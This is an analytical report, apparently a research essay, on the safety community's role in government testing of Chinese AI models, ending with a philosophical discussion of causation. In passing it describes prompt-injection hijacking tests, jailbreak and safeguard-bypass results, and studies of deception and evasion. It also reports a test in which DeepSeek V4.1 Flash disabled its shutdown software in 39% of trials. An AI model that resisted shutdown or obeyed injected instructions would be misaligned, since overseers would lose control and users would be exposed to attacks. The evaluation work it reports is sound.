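*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 critical flaws in web applications, chosen from a database that the US government maintains. The researchers rebuilt each vulnerable application, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw, and counted an attack as successful if the model achieved any one of eight goals, such as logging in as the administrator. Most of the researchers were at the University of Illinois. Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences paid for part of the work, and the researchers thank the American institute for helping to develop the benchmark. Some of the institute's staff with safety backgrounds may have contributed.

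These two benchmarks used to matter much more. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, they were the only cyber benchmarks in its results. Kimi solved 40% of Cybench, against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. By the following spring, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it used neither, probably because models had become too good at them. The best agents that Zhu and colleagues tested had managed only 13% of CVE-Bench without a description of the flaw, but *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for an OpenAI model on the benchmark's first version in February 2026. It also notes that auditors had found faults in the original scoring. A grant for a benchmark can thus contribute to several government tests, but most of that influence can disappear within two years.

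### The general-ability benchmarks

GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by researchers at New York University with a safety purpose in mind. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes their hope that such hard questions would allow realistic experiments in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. According to the paper, scalable oversight was popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had attracted little interest elsewhere. CAISI uses GPQA only to compare models' scientific knowledge, which has nothing to do with that original purpose.

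Humanity's Last Exam is one of the six older benchmarks and the only component made by a member of the safety community. The Center for AI Safety organised it with Scale AI. But it was designed to measure academic knowledge, and was written because models were scoring above 90% on existing exams (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Its 2,500 questions especially emphasise mathematics. A high score alone would show that a model has learned a lot, but not that it could help with an attack. Two more of the older benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, are later versions of MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and other researchers wrote before he co-founded the Center for AI Safety.

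The other sets in this group have little to do with the community. OpenAI produced SWE-Bench Verified, which has models repair faults in real software, and FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems. CAISI wrote PortBench, which has models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI keeps the tasks private so developers cannot train on them. The three mathematics sets use problems from American student contests and a mock exam, and any other contest would have worked almost as well.

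### Safeguards and hijacking

CAISI also built the three sets that measure safeguards and security. In HijackEval, an agent works through simulated emails, calendar entries and documents in which the testers have hidden malicious instructions. CAISI tries public attacks first, then uses an automated system to search for stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes related work with the company Gray Swan, the British institute and several leading developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each. CAISI was to receive the competition's data, including the attackers' strategies, to improve its measurements. A security company could therefore have supplied much of what HijackEval needs.

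The cyber safeguard set has 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. CAISI's staff gave each request to the model directly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. The biology set contains sensitive questions, and CAISI records whether the model answers and in how much detail, but doesn't check whether the answers are right. Both sets are private, and their origins are harder to establish. NIST said of the September 2025 tests that CAISI had built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies, but it did not name these partners. One of them could have been a biosecurity group with safety funding, or the biology questions could have come entirely from government scientists.

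### Inspect and the common scale

Many of these tests use Inspect, software that UK AISI wrote and says it released to the public in April 2024. Inspect sends prompts to a model, lets it use tools, keeps track of long exchanges and can have a second model grade the answers. CAISI used Inspect's standard agent, which follows a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes down its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. Each model had the same limit on text per task. CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect.

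The British government paid for Inspect, but the software has some connection to the safety community through the people with safety backgrounds in the British institute's senior technical posts. University and Google researchers had devised the ReAct pattern earlier. CAISI could have managed without Inspect, since Lee and Brumley had written their own software for running ExploitBench and METR had its own for agent tests. But CAISI would have had to do more programming, and its results would have been harder to compare with the British institute's.

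CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, the exam-scoring method that it had also used on DeepSeek V4. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models connect them. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds of success = 10^((model's score − task's difficulty) / 400)

A model whose score equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. Chess ratings use the same convention. CAISI fitted one scale for overall ability and another for cyber ability. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains, so one cyber benchmark counted for as much as three mathematics sets. CAISI could instead have taken a simple average over tasks every model had attempted, but that would have left out most of the older models.

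| Component | Maker | Link to the safety community | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Carnegie Mellon | None clear | ExploitGym |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI, from an Arizona State platform | Only through CAISI's staff | Other contest archives |
| Cybench (older) | Stanford | Open Philanthropy funding | InterCode-CTF, New York University's set |
| CVE-Bench (older) | University of Illinois | Part-funding from Open Philanthropy | Earlier, smaller sets of real flaws |
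| SWE-Bench Verified, FrontierScience | OpenAI | None clear | Other coding and science sets |
| PortBench | CAISI | Only through CAISI's staff | Other coding sets |
| Breakpoint (older; software engineering) | Academic researchers | None established | Other coding sets |
| GPQA | New York University | Purpose: research on oversight | Other science exams |
| Humanity's Last Exam (older) | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Made by a member | Other academic exams |
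| MMLU-Pro, MMMLU (older) | University researchers; OpenAI | Later versions of MMLU | Other academic exams |
| Three mathematics sets | CAISI, from student contests | Only through CAISI's staff | Other contests |
| HijackEval | CAISI | Only through CAISI's staff | Commercial attack data |
| Cyber and biology safeguard sets | CAISI, perhaps with partners | Unsettled | Security firms; government biologists |
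| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Through its makers | CAISI's or METR's own software |
| Item response theory | Educational testing | None | Simple averages |

### Counting the components

On the narrow criterion, a component counts if an organisation in the safety community made it or a safety funder helped pay for it. Three of the twenty components qualify: Cybench, CVE-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. GPQA would be a fourth if a safety funder supported its authors.

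The broad criterion also counts ideas and tools with roots in the community. It adds GPQA because of its purpose, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU because they derive from MMLU, and Inspect because of who made it. It could be stretched to include all eight sets that CAISI built, because Paul Christiano led the American institute's early work on testing. The total would then be fifteen, including three sets of problems from school and university maths contests, which is a good reason to distrust the broad criterion.

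A plain count gives those contest problems as much weight as an exploit test. The findings about dangerous capabilities used eight components: the four cyber benchmarks, the two safeguard sets, Inspect and item response theory. CAISI used only six of these on GLM-5.2 itself. The other two, Cybench and CVE-Bench, affected the result only through other models' scores.

| Components counted | Narrow | Broad | Broad, plus all that CAISI built |
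|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) | 15 (75%) |
| The 8 behind dangerous-capability findings | 2 (25%) | 3 (38%) | 6 (75%) |
| The 6 of those used on GLM-5.2 itself | 0 | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |

The community's share therefore ranges from nothing to three-quarters, depending on who counts as a contributor and which components matter. The narrow figures, which are low, are the most defensible. They would have been much higher for the cyber part of the Kimi K2 Thinking test eight months earlier, where both benchmarks had received funding from Open Philanthropy.

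These percentages describe where the testing method came from and don't estimate what the community caused. Cybench counts in full under the narrow criterion even though two similar collections existed. An outside method such as item response theory counts as zero, even if someone from a safety group suggested using it.

### METR's tasks and the British cyber range

The same exercise gives a very different result for METR's June 2025 report on DeepSeek and Qwen models. METR used its own autonomy tasks and agent software, and its staff spent about one working day per model on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. METR is part of the safety community, so on the narrow criterion nearly the whole method came from that community.

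METR's way of scoring also resembles CAISI's. If *t* is the time a human expert needs for a task, METR estimates the model's chance of success as σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ is the logistic curve that CAISI also uses. *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while CAISI infers it from which models succeed. METR's result is easier to explain to an official, but it depends on paying experts to attempt the tasks. Cybench avoided most of that cost by using times that contest organisers had already recorded.

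The test of Kimi K3 falls between the two. UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, which a university made, and "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that UK AISI built. On the narrow criterion, neither counts as the community's work, because UK AISI is a government body. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a copy of a working network on which people can practise attack and defence. Armed forces and security firms had used such ranges for years before anyone tried them on language models. But UK AISI's safety researchers may have influenced how its staff adapted this old training exercise to measure AI agents.

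### A tool, a procedure and a question

An evaluator can adopt tools from the safety community, such as benchmarks or software. It can also adopt procedures, such as careful elicitation, and questions, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Counting components captures the tools fairly well but misses most of the procedures and questions, which don't come with a record of who developed them.

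Elicitation matters because a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the tester did not try hard enough. To get the best performance from GLM-5.2, CAISI set it to maximum reasoning and, for the mathematics sets, used a prompt from Z.ai. Scores on those sets were 5–10% lower without the prompt. On ExploitBench, CAISI turned on automatic coaching, which prompts the model again partway through a task. In Lee and Brumley's tests, coaching raised the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained some control over memory from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. GLM 5.1 stayed at three. A tester's choice of procedure can therefore change which model looks more dangerous.

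METR and other safety groups did a lot to make elicitation a normal part of testing AI models. But people who test computer systems by attacking them already had a similar habit, because real attackers will use the best method they can find. CAISI makes this argument in its account of the hijacking competition and attributes it partly to security researchers. Stanford's group also tried several agent designs on its two best models and gave each one three attempts. CAISI could have learned the procedure from either tradition, and nothing in the GLM-5.2 assessment shows which. CAISI also didn't use the most thorough version of the procedure, since it tested no model with its trained refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

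For cyberattacks, the history does not strongly support the argument that the safety community's most distinctive contribution was recognizing that AI systems might be dangerous enough to need testing, rather than building the tests. In 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a contest in which machines found, exploited and repaired software flaws with no human help. David Brumley, who led the winning team, later co-wrote ExploitBench. The third-place team included Yan Shoshitaishvili, who went on to help create the Arizona State platform that supplied CTF-Archive-Diamond. People who were working on automated hacking before large language models existed thus contributed to both of the cyber benchmarks that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2.

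Biosecurity has a similar history. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that could help someone cause harm, such as making a vaccine ineffective, and specialists argued for years about which results were too dangerous to publish. Asking whether a chatbot would explain the same things is a fairly small extension of that work. The safety community may well have asked sooner than others would have, but the underlying concern came from biosecurity.

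The safety community has a much stronger claim to the tests of autonomy. Security researchers have studied programs that copy themselves since the 1980s, but those programs do what they were written to do. The safety community spent years on the possibility that a capable system might copy itself, acquire resources or evade control when nobody had asked it to. METR's tasks on self-copying and AI research come from that concern. UK AISI also listed agent capabilities alongside cyber, chemical and biological ones when it described its first tests in May 2024. But CAISI had no test for this in its assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and the attack on the simulated network measures what Kimi K3 can do when someone directs it. The most recent government tests of Chinese models therefore omit the question that owes most to the safety community, which in the public record appears most clearly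 in METR's tests.

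## Would these tests have happened without the safety community?

Without the safety community, someone outside DeepSeek might still have tested its models, but later, less well, or only for price and censorship. So for each tester, we need to estimate whether any outside test would have happened, how much later, whether it would have covered dangerous capabilities, and how good it would have been.

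All four estimates require imagining what would have happened without the safety community, and it is easy to change too much. A workable version supposes that the community's people and funders had worked on other causes from about 2021. In that history, ChatGPT still comes out in November 2022, DeepSeek still publishes R1 in January 2025, and officials in Washington still worry about Chinese AI. Starting much earlier would remove some of the people who built OpenAI and Anthropic, so the models might differ as well as the tests.

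Even short delays in testing matter because developers replace their models quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. A test of GLM-5.2 that came three months late would have covered a model Z.ai had already replaced.

### Governments had their own reasons

The Trump administration asked for tests of Chinese models, and most of its stated reasons were commercial or political. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. According to NIST, CAISI also had to assess the adoption of foreign AI systems, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' systems had security flaws or foreign influence. CAISI published its first DeepSeek results about two months after the plan came out.

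Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed CAISI's findings on DeepSeek as proof that American AI "dominates". CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. An administration could have wanted this information without any influence from the safety community. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models appears in a passage on free speech and concerns censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points. A separate passage calls for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and weapons.

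Some members of Congress wanted the same information. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI keep publishing its reports. Budd, a Republican, argued that the reports showed how Chinese models compared with American ones and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms, but he did not mention catastrophic risk.

NIST also had long experience comparing other people's software. It has run public tests of face recognition programs since 2000, and Chinese companies such as Yitu and SenseTime have entered them, so testing a Chinese AI product was not a new idea. But those companies sent NIST their programs, and NIST measured how often they matched faces correctly. Staff with that background would probably have measured DeepSeek's accuracy well. NIST's computer security specialists might also have tested whether attackers could hijack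 DeepSeek's agents, but it is harder to say who would have added questions about biological weapons.

Without the safety community, the security services would have been the most likely to run cyber tests. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. In 2023 British ministers wrote that only governments could run tests related to national security, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. The security services would probably have tested Chinese models sooner or later without any prompting from the safety community.

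The security services could have done much of this testing, but they would have kept most of the results secret. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, as the Office of Senator Budd pointed out. A secret test can help a government defend its own networks, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to use DeepSeek, and it does little to spread a testing norm.

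### China's own tests

The Chinese state has also developed its own testing rules. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a benchmark. The benchmark will cover 31 risks and measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine automated stress tests with human checks to look for data leaks, false answers and weakness to jailbreaks. A third national safety framework followed in September.

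None of the six headings is about a model's ability to attack a network or help someone make a weapon, although some of the 31 risks may touch on these. The work had also barely started in July. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that Beijing would have had models tested for forbidden content and reliability whatever the safety community did, but weak evidence that it would have had them tested for dangerous capabilities.

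The safety community doesn't seem to have had much influence on the industry ministry's plan. Regulators anywhere might check for privacy and fairness, and China had content rules before it took an interest in AI risk. "Value alignment" sounds like the community's term, but a Chinese regulator may use it to mean agreement with official values.

The safety community's influence is easier to see in the work of Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the group ran 34 evaluations on a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. When Fangcun's researchers warned the model that a shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. They used DeepSeek's public service and received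 no money, free computing or special access from the company.

Fangcun is a Chinese outside evaluator that tested a Chinese developer on questions similar to METR's, but it is poor evidence that such tests would have happened without the safety community. Anthropic had published experiments on blackmail by AI agents in 2025, and the American safety nonprofit Palisade Research had published similar ones on resistance to shutdown. Fangcun tested for both behaviours, so it probably took its questions from the community, even if its staff and money came from elsewhere.

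### Who pressed for the institutes

The British taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023, began with a mission broader than safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI industry as other parts of that mission. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, it kept the safety research and the technology department took back the rest. Britain would therefore probably have had an AI taskforce in 2023 without the safety community, but the taskforce would have been much less likely to become a permanent testing institute.

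Ministers gave reasons that other governments could have reached on their own. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Developers were testing their own models without a common standard, and no government could check the results. Ministers wanted to understand the technology before they regulated it, and they expected safer AI to encourage adoption.

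Their list of tests shows more of the community's influence. Alongside misuse, harm to society and weak safeguards, it included loss of control, meaning whether a model could deceive the people running it, copy itself, or adapt when they tried to intervene. Few officials would have listed loss of control in 2023 if nobody had spent years arguing that it was a risk.

Ministers did not say who had persuaded them, so we have to infer it from the order of events. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" appeared in the same month as the taskforce. In late May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than a week later all three signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The meeting and the statement came too late to explain why Sunak created the taskforce, but they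 may well explain why it turned towards safety. If the company heads did most of the persuading, the community can claim only part of the credit, because the companies had their own interests in how governments would treat them.

The American institute came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the Commerce Department set it up that November. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft parts of the order, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. This is the most direct evidence that the community's money reached the people writing American policy. However, the provisions Politico linked to RAND were mainly requirements that developers report to the government, not the plan for an institute. The White House announced the institute during the British safety summit, so the two governments may also have been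 responding to each other.

### What was ready in 2025

Without the institutes, demand for tests of Chinese models would still have arisen in 2025, but few people in either government would have been ready to run them. CAISI had existed in some form for twenty months when the White House published the Action Plan. About two months later, it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. A department that had to hire a team and write its own tests could not have worked that fast.

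The British institute's early history gives a rough idea of how long a new team would have taken. The taskforce published its first test results in May 2024, thirteen months after its announcement in April 2023, even with £100 million and strong support from the prime minister. An American team that started from nothing in July 2025 and worked at the same pace would have published in August 2026, eleven months after CAISI did. NIST's existing staff might have shortened the delay, but the centre's small budget and the shortage of suitable researchers would have lengthened it.

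The British institute, UK AISI, had also been testing open-weight models well before it published its joint report on Kimi K3, although it published little about Chinese models at first. In its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyber tasks, it put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. It also mentioned internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which had found a gap of six to ten months.

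The readiness argument is the best one for giving the community credit, but it mainly supports the claim that the community made the tests happen sooner. It doesn't show that governments would never have had tests without the community. It also assumes that the institutes wouldn't have existed without the community, which is more plausible for the British institute than for the American one.

### The changes at CAISI in 2026

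In 2026 the Trump administration changed the centre's leadership and reportedly tried to stop it from publishing. These events are a rough test of how much the work depended on particular people.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre. He lasted four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that Burns had not finished the joining process when the department picked someone else. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal battle with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.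 If the Post is right, officials objected to Burns's former employer, not to testing.

His replacement, Chris Fall, came from outside the safety community. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. The centre would probably have had a director like him if the safety community had never existed. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, about a week after his appointment, so staff must have done most of that work before he arrived.

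Officials then reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June that reported this, based on unnamed sources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports the pause. Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it is not a neutral observer of CAISI.

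Yet CAISI published two reports on Chinese models in July. According to CAISI (2026), it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, but the document cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so the public version must have come out on or after that date. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* quotes an official who said the appointment had always been temporary. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out three days later, when NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was acting head of the centre.

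The series continued after July, although the centre's list of news items might suggest it ended then. On 17 September CAISI published a test of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites this test alongside Anthropic's own tests of the model.

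Testing therefore continued after the removal of a director who had come from Anthropic, the appointment of one from outside the community, and his departure. The three reports after the June order were all about Chinese models. The order may have covered only American models, or officials may have made an exception for results that showed American models ahead. Either way, political demand for facts about Chinese AI seems to have been strong enough to keep the reports coming.

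These events provide much less evidence about what would have happened without the safety community, because the staff and methods were already in place. Transformer still named Paul Christiano as the centre's head of AI safety that summer, after the order to stop. The software and most of the benchmarks also came from earlier tests. A director who stays for three months can approve or block a report, but has little time to replace the people who write it. Finding out how much the tests depended on the community would require replacing the technical team and seeing which questions the new team asked.

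The GLM-5.3 report comes a little closer to that. Christiano had apparently returned to ARC by early August, probably before CAISI finished testing the model, which Z.ai released that month. CAISI could evidently produce a cyber test without him, at least for a few weeks and with the colleagues and tools he had left behind. But this report and the one on Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 had also covered biology, hijacking and general ability.

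### Who could have replaced the testers

By late 2026, many more organisations could have run these tests in the safety community's place than in 2023. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, is the clearest case of a company building a dangerous-capability test for a government. Experts selected its questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, because earlier benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests. Scale found that models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Models also answered most of the questions they had identified as open to misuse.

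Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the company could "easily" do the same in any other field the government cared about. His claim is plausible for chemistry and cyberattacks, where plenty of experts work outside the safety community, though he was selling a product. DualChem still doesn't clearly show that such tests would have happened without that community, because Fenkell said the partnership grew out of Scale's dealings with the original AI Safety Institute. Scale was able to build the test, but the government was its customer and chose chemistry as the subject.

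Security firms need less help from a government customer. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once and never refused. The article also mentions that Reuters had counted at least 20 studies and evaluations of deception, hidden failures or evasion by agents running on Chinese models. Given this work and A Security's comparison in November, someone would probably have tested these developers' models for cyber risks by the end of 2026 even without the safety community.

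Other testers are less independent of the community than they look. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has close ties to the community and competes with Z.ai. They found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test of GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. The model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan founded its institute in 2024, after Britain and the United States founded theirs, so it might not exist without them.

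Government demand for outside tests has also broadened. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new task force on AI, said in October that the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own safety work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which gave officials a concrete reason to want independent checks. Such incidents might have led governments to build testing institutes in 2026 even if they had not done so in 2023.

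### Estimates for each tester

The ranges below are the author's judgement, based on the evidence above but not calculated from it. Someone who knew how the two governments reached their decisions could narrow the ranges considerably. Each row describes a scenario in which the safety community had been absent since about 2021. A replacement for METR could be any outside evaluator that tested DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models, while a replacement for either institute would be another body of the same government.

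| Tester | Chance of some published outside test within two years of the real one | Chance that it covers dangerous capabilities, if it happens | Delay before a test that covers them | Quality, with the real test as 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 95–99% | 60–85%; for autonomy, 10–30% | 6–18 months | 30–60% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 40–70% | 70–90% | 6–18 months | 40–70% |
| CAISI | 75–95% | 50–80% | 3–12 months | 50–80% |

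Quality is how much a well-informed reader would learn from the replacement test compared with the real one. It is the least certain column because it depends on details such as how hard the testers would have tried to get a model's best performance.

Somebody would almost certainly have tested DeepSeek without METR. Cisco, the network equipment company, published a test of R1 on 31 January 2025, five weeks before METR's report. Its researchers sent R1 50 harmful requests, and it refused none of them. But the requests came from HarmBench, a benchmark the Center for AI Safety helped write, so even this commercial test used the safety community's work. The test also measured R1's willingness to comply but not its capabilities. Commercial cyber tests would probably have filled part of that gap within 18 months.

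METR's measurements of autonomy are much harder to replace. They required a set of tasks with timings from human experts, and someone who cared whether a model could work for hours without supervision. A company that sells AI agents might have built something similar to advertise them, so the estimate for autonomy isn't lower than 10%. It would have had less reason to include tasks on self-copying.

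The British row has the lowest chance of any published test. Britain had less reason than the United States to show that Chinese models were behind, and GCHQ would have had good reasons to keep its results secret. If a British body had published something, it would probably have been about cyberattacks, which is why the figure for dangerous capabilities is high. The real institute's work would also be hard to match. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in recent models while crediting CAISI with none. Some of that quality comes from its funding, which a government could have provided without the safety community's advice.

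In CAISI's case, the American government's interest in Chinese models makes it very likely that some test would have been published anyway, though the British timetable suggests a delay of up to about a year. It is much less certain that the test would have covered dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department could have satisfied the Plan's passage on Chinese models with a report on censorship, without a single question about cyberattacks or biology. Private companies can write such reports. In October 2026 Vals AI, a firm that sells benchmark results, published *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), for which it put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages.

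## Does influence that passes through an independent tester reach the developer?

Even if the safety community helped make CAISI's tests possible, it was still CAISI's staff who chose to test GLM-5.2 and Z.ai's managers who chose how to respond to the result. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about whether one person's influence on an outcome still counts when the outcome also depends on another person's free decision, and the community would get much more credit under some of their answers than under others.

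### Free decisions

The best-known argument against giving credit comes from law. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law* that when people trace an outcome back to its cause, they usually stop at a free and deliberate human act. An encyclopedia entry with the same title describes a burglar whose victim calls the police. The officer who responds steals the victim's wallet. The officer would not have been in the house without the burglary, but a court would probably not hold the burglar responsible for the stolen wallet. Lawyers call the officer's theft a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causes. On this view, CAISI's decision to test a Chinese model breaks the chain between whoever wrote CAISI's tools and the model's developer.

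Hart and Honoré based their view on how people ordinarily explain events. People take normal conditions for granted and look for something unusual or something a person chose to do. Nobody says that oxygen caused a house fire, although the fire needed it. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers compares this account with recent psychology experiments and concludes that both principles, abnormality and choice, are well supported. The experiments show how people pick out causes, which helps predict whom they will praise, but they don't show that a funder should estimate impact the same way.

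The argument is also weaker for CAISI than for the burglar, because CAISI was doing what the government had set it up to do, while a police officer who steals is doing the opposite of his job. The encyclopedia entry suggests that we bear more of the risk for what we give others a reason to do than for what we merely give them an opportunity to do. People who argued that governments should test models for cyberattacks gave officials a reason, so they would have a better claim to credit than people who wrote benchmarks, which gave officials an opportunity. However, the Trump administration had plenty of its own reasons to test Chinese models.

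More generally, if every free decision broke the causal chain, METR's work with OpenAI would not count as influence either, because OpenAI also decides freely what to do about METR's findings. Anyone who dismisses the indirect route for this reason has to dismiss most of the direct route too. Courts have a good reason to stop tracing causes at some point, since they must decide who pays for a harm and can't make everyone pay, but a foundation that wants to know what its grants achieved does not have that reason.

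### Causes of causes

On the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, it doesn't matter whether a causal chain passes through someone's free decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes the theory he published in 1973 as the best known of its kind. In Lewis's sense, one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. A cause is any event that starts a chain in which each event depends on the one before. Causation is therefore transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.

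Lewis wanted chains because simple dependence gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. Suppose an assassin shoots a politician, and a second assassin would have fired if the first had lost his nerve. The politician would have died either way, so the death doesn't depend on the first assassin's decision. But once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has put his gun away. The death then depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin, so by this chain he counts as the cause. Similarly, if a security firm dropped its plan to test GLM-5.2 because CAISI was already doing so, CAISI would still be a cause of the public knowing about the model's cyber skills.

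In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis replaced yes-or-no dependence with influence, which comes in degrees. One event influences another if changes in how or when the first happens would change how or when the second happens. He still counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of influence connects them. This version suits benchmark authors quite well, because a harder set of questions would have changed the scores in CAISI's report even if CAISI would have published a report anyway.

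If causation is transitive, almost everything has a huge number of causes. Unwin (2010), in *Transitivity and the Ontology of Causation*, argues that it is very hard to stop everything from causing everything else, because chains that we want to keep separate often pass through the same events. The causes of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report would include the students who set the maths contest problems and the engineers who wrote the faulty code in Google's browser. The causes would also include the safety community, but knowing that is of very little use to a funder.

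### When the chain makes no difference

Other philosophers deny that a chain of causes is always enough. In a standard example from Michael McDermott, a right-handed man is about to press a button that will set off a bomb. A dog bites off his right forefinger, so he presses the button with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press with his left hand, and pressing the button caused the explosion, but it seems absurd to say that the dog caused the explosion.

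Hitchcock (2001) analyses cases like this with equations in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. Let B be 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. Let P be the hand that presses the button (left, right or none), and let E be 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't.

P = left if B = 1; P = right if B = 0

E = 1 if P = left or P = right; E = 0 if P = none

P depends on B, because without the bite the man would have used his right hand. E depends on P, because the bomb would not explode if nobody pressed the button. But if we change B from 1 to 0, P changes from left to right and E stays at 1. The explosion depends on whether the man presses the button, and the bite affects only which hand he uses. *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2022) sets out conditions under which this can't happen. Roughly, the first event must be able to change the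 middle one in the way that matters for the last one, but the bite can't make P equal "none".

Hitchcock tests whether there is an "active route" from cause to effect. To find one, we follow one path through the equations, hold everything off that path at its actual value, and check whether changing the first event changes the last. There is no active route from the dog to the explosion. There is one from the first assassin to the death, because the politician would survive if the first assassin didn't shoot and the second still didn't fire. So Hitchcock agrees with Lewis about the assassin but not about the dog. His test also differs from simply comparing outcomes with and without the contributor, which gives the first assassin no effect on whether the politician dies.

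The answer can depend on how we set up the equations. Suppose we replace P with two variables, L for a press with the left hand and R for a press with the right. If we hold R at 0 and take away the bite, nobody presses the button and the bomb doesn't explode, so the dog now has an active route. The same choice arises for a benchmark with a ready substitute. If one variable records which benchmark CAISI used, the benchmark's author looks like the dog in the original equations. If the unused substitute has its own variable, the author looks like the assassin. A funder can avoid this puzzle by asking how different the outcome would have been without the grant.

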